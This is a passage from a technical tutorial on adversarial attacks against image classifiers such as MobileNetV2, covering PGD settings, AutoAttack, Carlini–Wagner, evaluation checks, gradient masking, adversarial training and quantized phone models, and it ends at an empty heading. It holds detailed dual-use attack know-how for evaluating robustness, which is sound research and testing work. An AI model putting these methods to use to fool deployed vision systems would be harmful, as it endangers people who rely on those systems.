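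In the two-pixel network, four steps of 0.125 have the same total budget as the single step of 0.5. The first three steps lower x₁ and raise x₂, taking the loss to 0.97, 1.93 and 2.32. By then the gradient with respect to x₁ has changed sign, so the fourth step raises both pixels and ends at (0.35, 0.7) with a loss of 2.72. The highest loss anywhere within the budget is 2.77.

The clipping in step 4 is the projection in projected gradient descent (PGD). It replaces an image outside the permitted set with the nearest one inside it. Under an L∞ limit, each pixel value has its own interval, so the attacker can clip each value separately. Under an L2 limit, the attacker scales the whole perturbation down whenever its norm exceeds the limit. Clipping to the legal range afterwards can't push the norm above the limit, because it only moves values closer to the original.

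An iterative attack has to clip each step's result to within ε of the original image. If the code clips relative to the previous step's image instead, the allowed range shifts with each step, and ten steps can change a pixel by far more than ε.

### Step size, number of steps and restarts

If the step size is too small, the attack cannot use its full budget. Ten steps of 0.5/255 move a pixel by at most 5/255, even if the tester reports an ε of 8/255. Wang and colleagues set the step size α to ε/T, so a pixel reaches the limit only if its gradient has the same sign at all ten steps. If the sign reverses at one step, the pixel ends at 80% of the limit.

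A random start needs more total movement. A pixel value that begins at −ε must move 2ε to reach +ε, so ten steps of ε/10 can take it only halfway, while ten steps of ε/4 are enough. If the step size is too large, the image jumps between opposite faces of the ε-ball and never settles near a maximum. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) describe iterative attacks without restarts as highly sensitive to the step size, and choose it at random as a remedy that adds little computation.

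Croce and Hein compared fixed step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models trained to resist attacks. They found that ε/4 with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, most often gave the lowest accuracy. Kurakin and his co-authors kept the step size α at 1/255 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in units of 1/255. This gives 10 steps for 8/255 and 20 for 16/255.

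Adding more steps soon stops making the attack stronger. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss levelled off after a small number of steps, and Croce and Hein saw the same with most fixed step sizes. A 1,000-step attack may therefore be hardly stronger than a 20-step one. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack took 100 steps. Running 100 steps from each of 1,000 random starts, which requires 100,000 gradients per image, lowered accuracy to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 test images.

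Restarts help because different starting points lead to different maxima. If one run in ten succeeds on an image, ten independent runs have a 65% chance of at least one success. The tester should count the attack on an image as successful if any run succeeds, since averaging success rates across runs removes the benefit. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) initially reported averages over several runs. When its experiments used three random starts per image, success rates rose on every dataset, including ImageNet.

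Mądry and colleagues' results suggest that random restarts add little to PGD. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, although the maxima lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much better maxima than PGD. Restarts can still help on images close to the decision boundary, where small differences in loss matter and one run may succeed when most fail.

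For a standard ImageNet classifier such as MobileNetV2, ten steps with a step size between ε/10 and ε/4 are a reasonable start. Restarts are worth the extra computation mainly on adversarially trained models or when ε is very small, because a single run then leaves many images correctly classified.

### Losses and targeted attacks

The attacks so far follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, but the same procedure works with any differentiable function of the logits. Three common choices are below. The targeted versions are written so that the attacker maximizes them too. Here y is the true class, t is the target class, and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest logit.

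| Loss | Untargeted | Targeted at class t |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p(y) | log p(t) |
| Logit margin | largest wrong logit − z(y) | z(t) − largest other logit |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | (largest wrong logit − z(y)) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) | (z(t) − z(y)) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2) |

With cross-entropy, most code instead minimizes the loss for the target class t, so it subtracts α · sign(g). If the tester changes the label but not the sign, the attack moves the image away from the target.

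In the untargeted version, the margin is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. Croce and Hein introduced the DLR loss because multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the margin and can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as the previous section described. If the three largest logits are 12, 9 and 7 and the largest belongs to the true class, the margin is −3 and the DLR loss is −0.6. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes the margin to −30 but leaves the DLR loss the same. Across the models Croce and Hein tested for L∞ robustness, attacks using the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than attacks using the DLR loss, and at most 5 points lower.

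A positive targeted DLR loss means only that the target class t has a higher logit than the true class y. A third class may still have the highest logit, so the tester has to check the predicted label before counting a targeted success.

Many ImageNet classes are closely related, so an untargeted attack may only change the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another. To cause more serious errors, Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the model had assigned the lowest probability. Targeted attacks usually need more steps. Wang and colleagues use 300 for them and 10 for untargeted attacks. Some targets are also harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner reported separate results for the easiest target, a random target and the hardest target.

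### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the tester has to choose only the number of steps. The attack begins with a step size of 2ε, large enough to move a pixel from one face of the ε-ball to the other. With 100 steps, it checks whether to halve the step size after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far. The long first period lets the attack explore the whole ε-ball, and the later ones refine the best result.

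Averaged over the 43 models, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss. PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4 reduced it to 54.84%, 50.42% and 50.47%. A well-chosen fixed step leaves accuracy only one or two percentage points higher on average, so the main benefit of Auto-PGD is that it removes the risk of choosing a bad step size.

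AutoAttack, from the same paper, runs four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with untargeted cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
- FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, for 100 steps against each of the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, which makes 5,000 random trials guided by the model's scores and uses no gradients.

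Here, a targeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label. Targeting several specific classes often works better than using an untargeted loss. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model at 4/255, the untargeted DLR attack with five restarts reduced accuracy from 63.4% to 32.0%, and the targeted one reduced it to 27.7%. On what appears to be the CIFAR-10 model from the restart experiment, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 57.23%, and the targeted DLR attack reduced it to 54.94% with 900 steps per image. The 1,000 restarts had reduced accuracy to 52.9%, but that figure comes from only 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so its difference from 54.94% may be due to chance.

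Combining attacks is useful mainly because a single attack can fail on a particular model. On the ImageNet model, all four together left accuracy at 27.6%, only 0.1 points below the best single attack. But on one CIFAR-10 defense, FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, cut it to 20.44%. Each attack did badly on some model, but the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points worse than the best of the four.

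Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 models from published defenses and, for all but one, measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, and it is still in regular use. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it as the standard evaluation, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), on combinations of smallest-perturbation attacks, includes results for it with budgets of 4,000 to 12,000 queries. AutoAttack is usually unnecessary for a standard MobileNetV2, because a plain iterative attack already fools the model on nearly every image at common perturbation budgets.

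### Looking for the smallest perturbation

FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which give a success rate for one perturbation budget ε. Minimum-norm attacks, like the original search by Szegedy and colleagues, look for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each image. The sizes of these perturbations give the success rate at every budget, because the rate at ε is the share of images whose perturbation is no larger than ε. Each size is an upper bound on the true minimum, since a better search might find a smaller perturbation.

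DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the classifier as linear near the current image. For each class k other than the original label ŷ, it computes the gap f = z(ŷ) − z(k) and the gradient w of z(k) − z(ŷ). If the model were linear, the distance to the boundary with class k would be f/‖w‖₂ under L2 and f/Σ|wᵢ| under L∞. The L∞ distance is the ε at which FGSM's linear approximation predicts that the gap will close. DeepFool moves the image to the nearest boundary, recomputes everything and repeats until the label changes. Finally, it enlarges the perturbation by 2% to push the image across the boundary.

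At the starting point of the two-pixel network, the gap is 1 and the gradient is (−8, 4), so the L∞ distance is 1/12, or about 0.083. The value 1/12 is exact because no hidden unit switches on or off along the way.

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. On ImageNet, its average L2 perturbation was about 13 times smaller than FGSM's for CaffeNet and 25 times smaller for GoogLeNet. Part of that gap exists because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for all images with FGSM, large enough to get 90% of them misclassified, whereas DeepFool's perturbation size could vary from image to image.

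DeepFool has no target, although restricting it to the boundary with class t gives it one. Carlini and Wagner built theirs as a targeted attack from the start. Their L2 version minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(largest other logit − z(t), −κ)

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second pushes the image towards class t. With κ = 0, the second term has no effect once t has the highest logit. A larger κ keeps it active until t leads by a wider margin, which makes the misclassification more confident. The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the attack never changes the label, and if it is too large, the perturbation is larger than necessary, so Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that works. They also write each pixel value as ½(tanh w + 1) and optimize w, which keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1 without clipping.

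Their L∞ attack could make Inception v3 produce any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. Rounding to whole 8-bit values can erase perturbations this small, so they rounded every image before counting it as a success. Under L∞, however, their attack was only slightly better than a simple iterative one. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, both succeeded every time, with average distances of 0.013 for their attack and 0.014 for the iterative one. FGSM succeeded on only 51% of the images, with an average distance of 0.029.

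A minimum-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary of the model it attacks, so its examples may not fool another model, whose boundary is usually in a different place. *HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) tested six such attacks on CIFAR-10. All six fooled the standard model they were crafted on 100% of the time, but succeeded on less than 1% of images against one defended model.

HORNET instead measures how large a perturbation crafted on a surrogate must be to fool a particular target. It runs a fixed-budget attack on the surrogate, tries the image on the target, and doubles ε until the target makes an error. It then narrows ε by binary search, using up to 20 queries. Combined with PGD, it fooled the same defended target on 98.9% of images. That rate isn't comparable with success at a fixed budget, because HORNET can keep enlarging the perturbation until it works. It also uses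 feedback from the target, which a pure transfer attack doesn't have.

### The cost in forward and backward passes

Running times depend on the hardware, so the number of passes through the network is a better basis for comparison. The figures below are per image, for the settings described above.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 |
| I-FGSM, 10 steps | 10 | 10 |
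| I-FGSM, targeted, 300 steps | 300 | 300 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 10 restarts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Auto-PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 100 |
| AutoAttack, all four parts | about 7,800 | about 1,900 |
| DeepFool, 3 iterations | about 3 | about 3 per class compared |
| Carlini–Wagner, 20 values of c, 10,000 steps each | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| HORNET with 10-step PGD, 20 queries | 200 on the surrogate, 20 on the target | 200 on the surrogate |

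The AutoAttack total includes two forward passes and one backward pass for each step of FAB, as Croce and Hein describe in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). The total applies only to images that withstand every attack, because once one attack succeeds on an image, the tester can leave that image out of the rest. A standard model therefore takes far less computation to test than a robust one.

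Comparing all 1,000 ImageNet classes in DeepFool would take about 1,000 backward passes per iteration, so it is practical to consider only the classes with the highest logits. Carlini and Wagner deliberately ran their optimizer for more steps than it usually needed. In 92% of cases, 1,000 steps brought it within 5% of the best result, so a tester can save most of the computation and lose little.

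### The same attack in different libraries

Two implementations of the same attack can give very different results. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with a limit of 2,000 passes per image. For fixed-budget attacks, they searched for the smallest ε that succeeded, so that every attack produced a distance. They then measured how the model's accuracy fell as the allowed distance grew, and compared this with the result of using the smallest distance any attack found for each image. An attack scores 100% if it matches that smallest distance on every image.

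On ImageNet under L∞, Auto-PGD scored 97% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% in its original code. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original code used cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib used the DLR loss. This difference is a plausible cause of the gap, but they did not test it in isolation. In another library, ART, Auto-PGD did badly on CIFAR-10 because it made five random starts by default instead of one, and reached the limit on passes before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. The extra starts might have helped if the limit had been larger.

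None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, which supports Croce and Hein's design. But the difference was small on ImageNet under L∞, where the best attack, a targeted form of Auto-PGD, scored 99.2% and BIM scored 98%. In that setting, the choice of library and its defaults mattered much more than the choice between these two algorithms.

Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors. TorchAttacks's DeepFool, for example, could fail on a batch when a label equalled the number of classes. Many implementations return the last image they computed even if an earlier one was better. A tester should therefore set ε, the step size, the number of steps and restarts, and the loss explicitly, and report them along with the library and its version.

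## Checking a white-box result, and what to expect from MobileNetV2

A low success rate can mean that the model is robust or that the attack is broken. Several quick checks help to tell which. The first, which needs no attack, is whether the model's accuracy on unaltered images matches the published figure. Ciolino and colleagues ran their six attacks on Keras's ResNet50 as well as on MobileNetV2, and the attacks seemed to have no effect on ResNet50. But ResNet50 was classifying only 0.33% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with a published accuracy of 74.9%. The team traced the fault to the way their attack library preprocessed images.

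### The checks, in order

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, recommends comparing attacks whose order of strength is known in advance. For example, a larger ε-ball contains every image in a smaller one, so the best attack at 8/255 can't do worse than the best attack at 4/255. If the measured success rate is lower at 8/255, the attack there has missed adversarial examples.

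| Check | Likely causes if it fails |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy matches the published figure | Wrong preprocessing or class numbering |
| Success rises with ε and approaches 100% for very large ε | Wrong clipping bounds, steps too small to use the budget, useless gradients |
| Adding steps doesn't lower success | Step size too large, or code that returns the last image instead of the best |
| An iterative attack beats a one-step attack | The iterative attack gets stuck, or its code has an error |
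| A white-box attack beats a transferred one, and also beats random noise | Useless gradients |
| The loss climbs from step to step | Wrong sign, step size too large, or a gradient of zero |

The check on ε needs an iterative attack, because one large step can overshoot even on an ordinary model. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested 18 standard ImageNet models and found that targeted FGSM succeeded less than 3% of the time, and less often as ε grew. A targeted iterative attack with only ten steps had a high success rate on all 18.

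With ε at half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same plain grey square. The classifier must then give them all the same label, which is correct for only 0.1% of a validation set divided evenly among 1,000 classes. If accuracy is still 20% at that ε, the attack is not working properly.

When varying the number of steps, the tester should keep the step size fixed. If the step size is ε/T, doubling the number of steps T also halves each step, so the comparison mixes two changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising. According to the paper, white-box attacks at 8/255 on ImageNet should level off within 100 to 1,000 steps of 1/255. Attacks on a standard model usually need far fewer.

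When comparing the white-box attack with transferred images, it helps to look at individual photographs as well as averages. Images on which a transferred perturbation fools the model but the white-box attack doesn't are a good place to start looking for the fault. The tester can also plot the loss at each step for a handful of images. A flat line suggests that the gradient is zero, a falling line suggests a wrong sign, and a zigzag suggests steps that are too large.

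*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports most of these checks for one defended model. Accuracy was 76.81% after one step of PGD, 44.83% after 40 steps, and 70.13% on perturbations transferred from another model. As ε rose from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, accuracy under the 40-step attack fell from 44.83% to 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12%, and it reached 0% when the budget covered the whole pixel range. For images on which PGD had failed, sampling 100,000 random points in the ε-ball found no adversarial examples.

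The paper concludes that the defense doesn't rely on misleading gradients. But AutoAttack lowered the same model's accuracy to 39.43%, so PGD passed every check and still overstated the model's robustness by more than five points. The checks can detect a broken attack, but an attack that passes them may not be the strongest available.

### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients when they are of little use for finding adversarial examples, even though such examples exist nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defense can cause this:

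- Some defenses include an operation without a usable derivative, or one that is numerically unstable, so the gradient is missing or wrong.
- Randomized defenses change the image or the network on every run, so a single gradient is a poor estimate of the average one.
- Defenses that pass the image through many repeated computations can make the gradient vanish or explode.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 that were presented as resistant to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which can make gradient-based attacks fail even when the model is not robust. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

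Their main technique deals with missing derivatives. Suppose a defense cleans the image with a function g before passing it to the classifier f. If g has no useful derivative but changes the image only slightly, then g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can approximate g's derivative with that of the identity function. The attacker runs g normally on the forward pass and skips it on the backward pass, which gives the input gradient of f at g(x). Because this gradient is approximate, the attack may need more steps. For randomized defenses, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

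Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, then tested two ImageNet defenses. Their attacks reduced both to 0% accuracy at 4/255, a smaller budget than the original papers had considered. One of the defenses, Pixel Deflection, replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then removes the noise this creates. The replacement step has no useful derivative, so they used the approximation above. They also made the defended model output a chosen label 97% of the time, counting a success only if at least nine of ten random runs gave that label.

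The other defense puts a denoising neural network in front of a standard classifier. The denoiser is differentiable and not random, so nothing masked the gradient. Ordinary PGD, run through the denoiser and classifier together, reduced accuracy to 0% and made the classifier output the attacker's chosen label every time. The original paper covered only attackers who didn't know about the denoiser. Someone testing an app built on MobileNetV2 can make the same mistake by attacking the network alone and leaving out the app's preprocessing.

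Later defenses also show the warning signs of masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports that PGD with no limit on the perturbation failed to bring the Adversarial Interpolation defense to 0% accuracy. Accuracy under FGSM was far higher than under AutoAttack for both that defense and Feature Scatter.

Passing every check is weaker evidence. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of signs might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers had come to treat the list as conclusive anyway, especially for defenses that add random noise. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) partly address this with six automatic indicators that monitor the attack's optimization and suggest a fix for each kind of failure. They tested the indicators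 on more than 15 models.

A standard MobileNetV2 has no defense to mask its gradients, so a failed check on it almost always means a mistake in the code. Counting the zeros in the input gradient is a quick test. If most of the 150,528 entries are exactly zero, the likely cause is the rounding of probabilities described in an earlier section, and computing the loss from the logits should fix it.

### Rounding and saved images

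An attack computes pixel values as decimals, but PNG and JPEG files normally store whole numbers, so saving the image changes the perturbation. *DMS* (2024) lists three conversions in use, which round to the nearest whole number, drop the decimals, or always round up. Here is what each does to a pixel value that was originally 100:

| Value after the attack | Nearest | Decimals dropped | Rounded up |
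|---|---|---|---|
| 100.4 | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| 99.6 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 100.6 | 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 99.4 | 99 | 99 | 100 |

If ε is below 0.5/255, rounding to the nearest value restores the original image exactly, so an attack that fools the model on every array in memory could fail on all the saved files. If ε is 0.6/255, FGSM's changes of 0.6/255 round up to 1/255, and the saved perturbation exceeds its budget. Any 8-bit image that differs from the original must differ by at least 1/255 in some pixel value. Results for smaller budgets show how the network responds to decimal inputs, which can be useful for comparing models, but nobody can carry out those attacks with an ordinary image file.

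Dropping the decimals is worse because it erases small increases and turns small decreases into a full step. The mistake is easy to make because converting an array to 8-bit integers in Python drops the decimals by default.

At larger budgets, the effect depends on the attack. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, ran 20 published tools and counted successes before and after converting the results to whole-number pixels. Fourteen of the tools lost some. On 100 ImageNet photographs, several attacks that had succeeded every time gave these results:

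| Attack | Success before conversion | Success after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 100% | 10% |

The tools attacked different models, so the table can't be used to rank them. The pattern still makes sense, because the basic iterative method changes pixel values in whole-number steps, which rounding leaves unchanged. The other three are minimum-norm attacks, which produce images so close to the decision boundary that rounding can restore the right label.

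Carlini and Wagner described the damage from rounding as slight. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they repaired weakened images by searching nearby whole-number images, changing one pixel value at a time, and this never failed. Bu and colleagues' much lower figure probably comes from converting the images without that repair. *DMS* instead uses the gradient to decide which way to round each value.

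Choosing ε as a whole number of 1/255 steps avoids part of the problem, because rounding to the nearest value then can't push a pixel outside the budget if the original pixels are also whole numbers of steps. Bu and colleagues found that FGSM on MNIST lost a few successes at ε = 0.3, which is 76.5/255, and none at 76/255.

Resizing can spoil this, because it may leave even the unaltered photograph with decimal values, as it does in TensorFlow's tutorial. The tester should round the resized photograph before the attack begins, and measure the perturbation from that version. After the attack, the steps are:

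1. Convert the image to the 0-to-255 scale, round to the nearest whole number and save it as a PNG, which loses nothing further. JPEG compression alters the pixels again.
2. Load the file without resizing or cropping it a second time, since either would blur or remove part of the perturbation.
3. Check that no value differs from the original by more than ε.
4. Run the model on the loaded image and count successes from this result only.

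According to *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019), many papers measure perturbations after rounding, but some don't report whether they did. Comparing results between two papers can therefore be misleading at budgets of 1/255 or 2/255, but at 8/255 rounding usually makes little difference for a fixed-budget attack.

### The standard pretrained weights

Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, attacked 14 pretrained PyTorch models on 1,000 images, one per class, that every model had classified correctly. The success rate on MobileNetV2, averaged over FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, was 97.63%. This is consistent with the accuracy drop Ciolino and colleagues measured, which implies that their attacks fooled the model on about 93% of the images it had classified correctly.

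A standard model fails at much smaller budgets than some of those attacks used. In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 architectures under matched settings and attacked them with L∞ budgets of 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255, along with budgets in other norms. Their text gives no separate figures for MobileNetV2, but the ranking gives a rough upper limit. MobileNetV2 wasn't in the top five when each model had to withstand all the attacks together. ViT-B/16, a transformer (a network that compares patches of the image with one another), came fourth, and it withstood them on 22.3% of images at the smallest budgets, 0.06% at the middle ones and none at the largest. A tester should therefore expect MobileNetV2 to withstand strong attacks on fewer than a quarter of images at 0.5/255 and on almost none at 2/255. If ten steps of PGD at 8/255 leave a standard MobileNetV2 with 20% accuracy,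 the attack needs debugging.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the main way to make a model withstand such attacks, and one of the few defenses in which Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masked gradients. Instead of the average loss on the original training images, it lowers the average of the worst loss within each image's ε-ball:

minimize, over the weights, the average of [ the maximum of L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

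The trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights using the altered images. K steps of PGD add K forward and backward passes to each update, which takes a lot of compute on more than a million photographs.

Awad and colleagues used free adversarial training, a version of adversarial training that takes less compute. It gets the gradients for both the weights and the pixels from a single backward pass and updates the two together. It trains on each batch four times in a row, carrying the perturbation over from one pass to the next. They trained 36 architectures this way, with ε = 2/255 and a step size of 0.6/255, then tested each model with 20 steps of PGD on all 50,000 validation images. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for some of these models, in order of clean accuracy. The last column is accuracy at 2/255 as a share of clean accuracy.

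| Model | Parameters | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | 5/255 | Share kept at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 2.6M | 56.6 | 41.5 | 27.4 | 16.4 | 9.3 | 5.1 | 48% |
| **MobileNetV2** | 3.5M | 58.5 | 43.5 | 30.0 | 19.4 | 11.7 | 6.9 | 51% |
| ViT-Base/32 | 88.2M | 59.3 | 42.6 | 27.5 | 16.5 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 46% |
| ResNet50 | 25.6M | 60.6 | 45.3 | 31.5 | 20.6 | 13.2 | 8.2 | 52% |
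| DenseNet121 | 8.1M | 63.5 | 48.0 | 33.3 | 21.5 | 13.3 | 8.1 | 52% |
| NASNetLarge | 88.9M | 63.5 | 50.9 | 38.3 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 12.8 | 60% |
| ResNetRS101 | 63.7M | 68.6 | 54.3 | 40.0 | 28.1 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 58% |
| ViT-Large/16 | 304.3M | 72.4 | 54.7 | 36.6 | 22.2 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 51% |

This MobileNetV2 classifies 30% of images correctly under attack at 2/255, where a standard model would get almost none right. But its clean accuracy is about 13 points below the 71.3% of the standard Keras weights. Its accuracy under attack also keeps falling as the perturbation grows beyond the budget used in training.

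These figures are probably somewhat too high, because they come from one attack with one loss. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 version of MobileNetV2 had 44.42% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, slightly better than a ResNet-20 at 43.12%. When the attack used Carlini and Wagner's loss instead, MobileNetV2 fell to 30.24% and ResNet-20 only to 39.78%. The drop may be smaller on ImageNet, where Yu and colleagues found almost no difference between cross-entropy and a margin loss on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Running AutoAttack on Awad and colleagues' model would still be worthwhile.

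RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Hein and others started in 2020, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. MobileNetV2's 11.7% at that budget isn't directly comparable with a RobustBench score, because PGD is a weaker attack than AutoAttack and Awad and colleagues trained for only half that budget.

### Are small models more fragile?

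Researchers often describe compact networks as easier to fool. For example, *Super-Efficient Super Resolution for Fast Adversarial Defense at the Edge* (2021) describes MobileNetV2 as significantly less robust than ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 in its tests of a defense based on image upscaling. But the networks in such comparisons differ in architecture and usually in training, as well as in number of parameters.

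Juraev and colleagues' results make size look doubtful as an explanation. MobileNetV3-Small has about a million fewer parameters than MobileNetV2 and lower clean accuracy, but the average attack success rate on it was also lower, at 92.27%. On MobileNetV3-Large, which has more parameters than either, the average was 91.10%. They credit MobileNetV3's activation functions and channel-reweighting module, but they didn't test these parts separately. Their attacks were also too weak to measure the larger models properly. The average success rate on Inception-ResNet-v2 was only 40.23%, although Su and colleagues reached nearly 100% on that architecture by tuning the attack settings for each model.

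In Awad and colleagues' results, size makes little consistent difference among models with similar clean accuracy. ViT-Base/32 has 25 times as many parameters as MobileNetV2 and almost the same clean accuracy, but it does worse at every budget. ResNet50 has seven times as many, and keeps 52% of its clean accuracy at 2/255 against MobileNetV2's 51%. ViT-Large/16 is 14 points more accurate than MobileNetV2 on clean images, but the two are level at 5/255. One exception is NASNetLarge, which has the same clean accuracy as DenseNet121 and 11 times as many parameters, and is about five points more accurate at 2/255. Size may help some architectures, but these two networks differ in many other ways. The transformers were also trained differently from the convolutional networks, so those comparisons don't isolate size either.

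Tang and colleagues come closer to a fair test, since they trained several widths of MobileNetV2 identically. Robustness rose with size in most network families, but not reliably for MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 or ShuffleNetV2, another compact design. Architecture mattered even when size and clean accuracy were nearly equal. Under PGD at 0.5/255, a WideResNet scored 36.6% and a RepVGG network 23.7%.

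The effect of clean accuracy depends on how the models were trained. Among standard models, Su and colleagues found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. They fitted a formula for the average L∞ distance to a randomly chosen wrong class, using the six models with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness:

distance ≈ 0.029 × ln(error rate) + 0.062

Halving the error rate shortens the predicted distance by 0.02, more than half of the distance for AlexNet, the most robust of the 18. A small version of the original MobileNet didn't fit this trade-off. Its accuracy of 59.1% was close to AlexNet's 56.9%, but it was among the easiest models to fool. This is the best evidence here for the claim about small models, although AlexNet is also a much older and simpler design. Awad and colleagues' adversarially trained models mostly show the opposite trend, with higher clean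 accuracy usually accompanied by higher accuracy at 1/255 and 2/255. This is partly due to the measure, since a model that gets more images right to begin with can lose more of them before it falls behind.

Training has the clearest effect. When Tang and colleagues changed only the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, a wide MobileNetV3's score under PGD rose from 11.4% to 21.6%. The same change usually made ResNets less robust. Adversarial training can matter even more. At 4/255, Awad and colleagues' ResNet50 had 13.2% accuracy, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Yu and colleagues tested kept 30.08% under a stronger attack. Its higher accuracy is probably due to the larger budget used in its training. These two models differ by about 17 points despite having the same architecture, whereas ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 differ by 1.5 points at 4/255 after the same training.

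## Attacking the quantized copy that runs on a phone

Keras and PyTorch provide MobileNetV2's weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. A phone app often runs a quantized copy of the model, which uses 8-bit integers for its weights and activations (the values passed between layers). The software that runs this copy usually computes only the forward pass, so an attacker has to get the gradient another way.

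### What the conversion does

Batch normalization in a finished model is a fixed multiplication and addition, so the converter usually starts by merging it into the convolution before it. If a filter weight is 0.4 and batch normalization multiplies the channel by 1.5 and adds 0.2, the converter can store a weight of 0.6 and a bias of 0.2 and drop the separate step. The merged layer computes the same function, so merging neither helps nor hinders an attacker.

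Next, the converter replaces the floating-point numbers with integers. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati (2021), in *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms*, give the standard formula for recovering the approximate original value:

value = (integer − zero point) × scale

The scale is the gap between neighbouring levels, and the zero point is the integer that represents 0. An 8-bit integer can take 256 values, from −128 to 127. The output of ReLU6 always lies between 0 and 6, so the scale can be 6/255, or about 0.0235, with a zero point of −128.

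For an activation of 3.1, dividing by the scale gives 131.75, which rounds to 132, and adding the zero point of −128 gives 4. Converting the stored 4 back gives (4 + 128) × 0.0235, or about 3.106. The error is 0.006, and for values in this range it can't exceed half a level, about 0.012. MobileNetV2's linear bottlenecks also produce negative values, so they need a different zero point. For a range of −2 to 4, the scale is the same and the zero point is −43.

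The converter can read the range of the weights directly, but the range of the activations depends on the image, so in static post-training quantization the converter estimates it by running sample images through the network. Quantization-aware training includes the rounding during training so the weights can adapt to it. With 8-bit weights, MobileNetV2 takes up about 3.5 megabytes instead of 14.

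### Getting a gradient through the rounding

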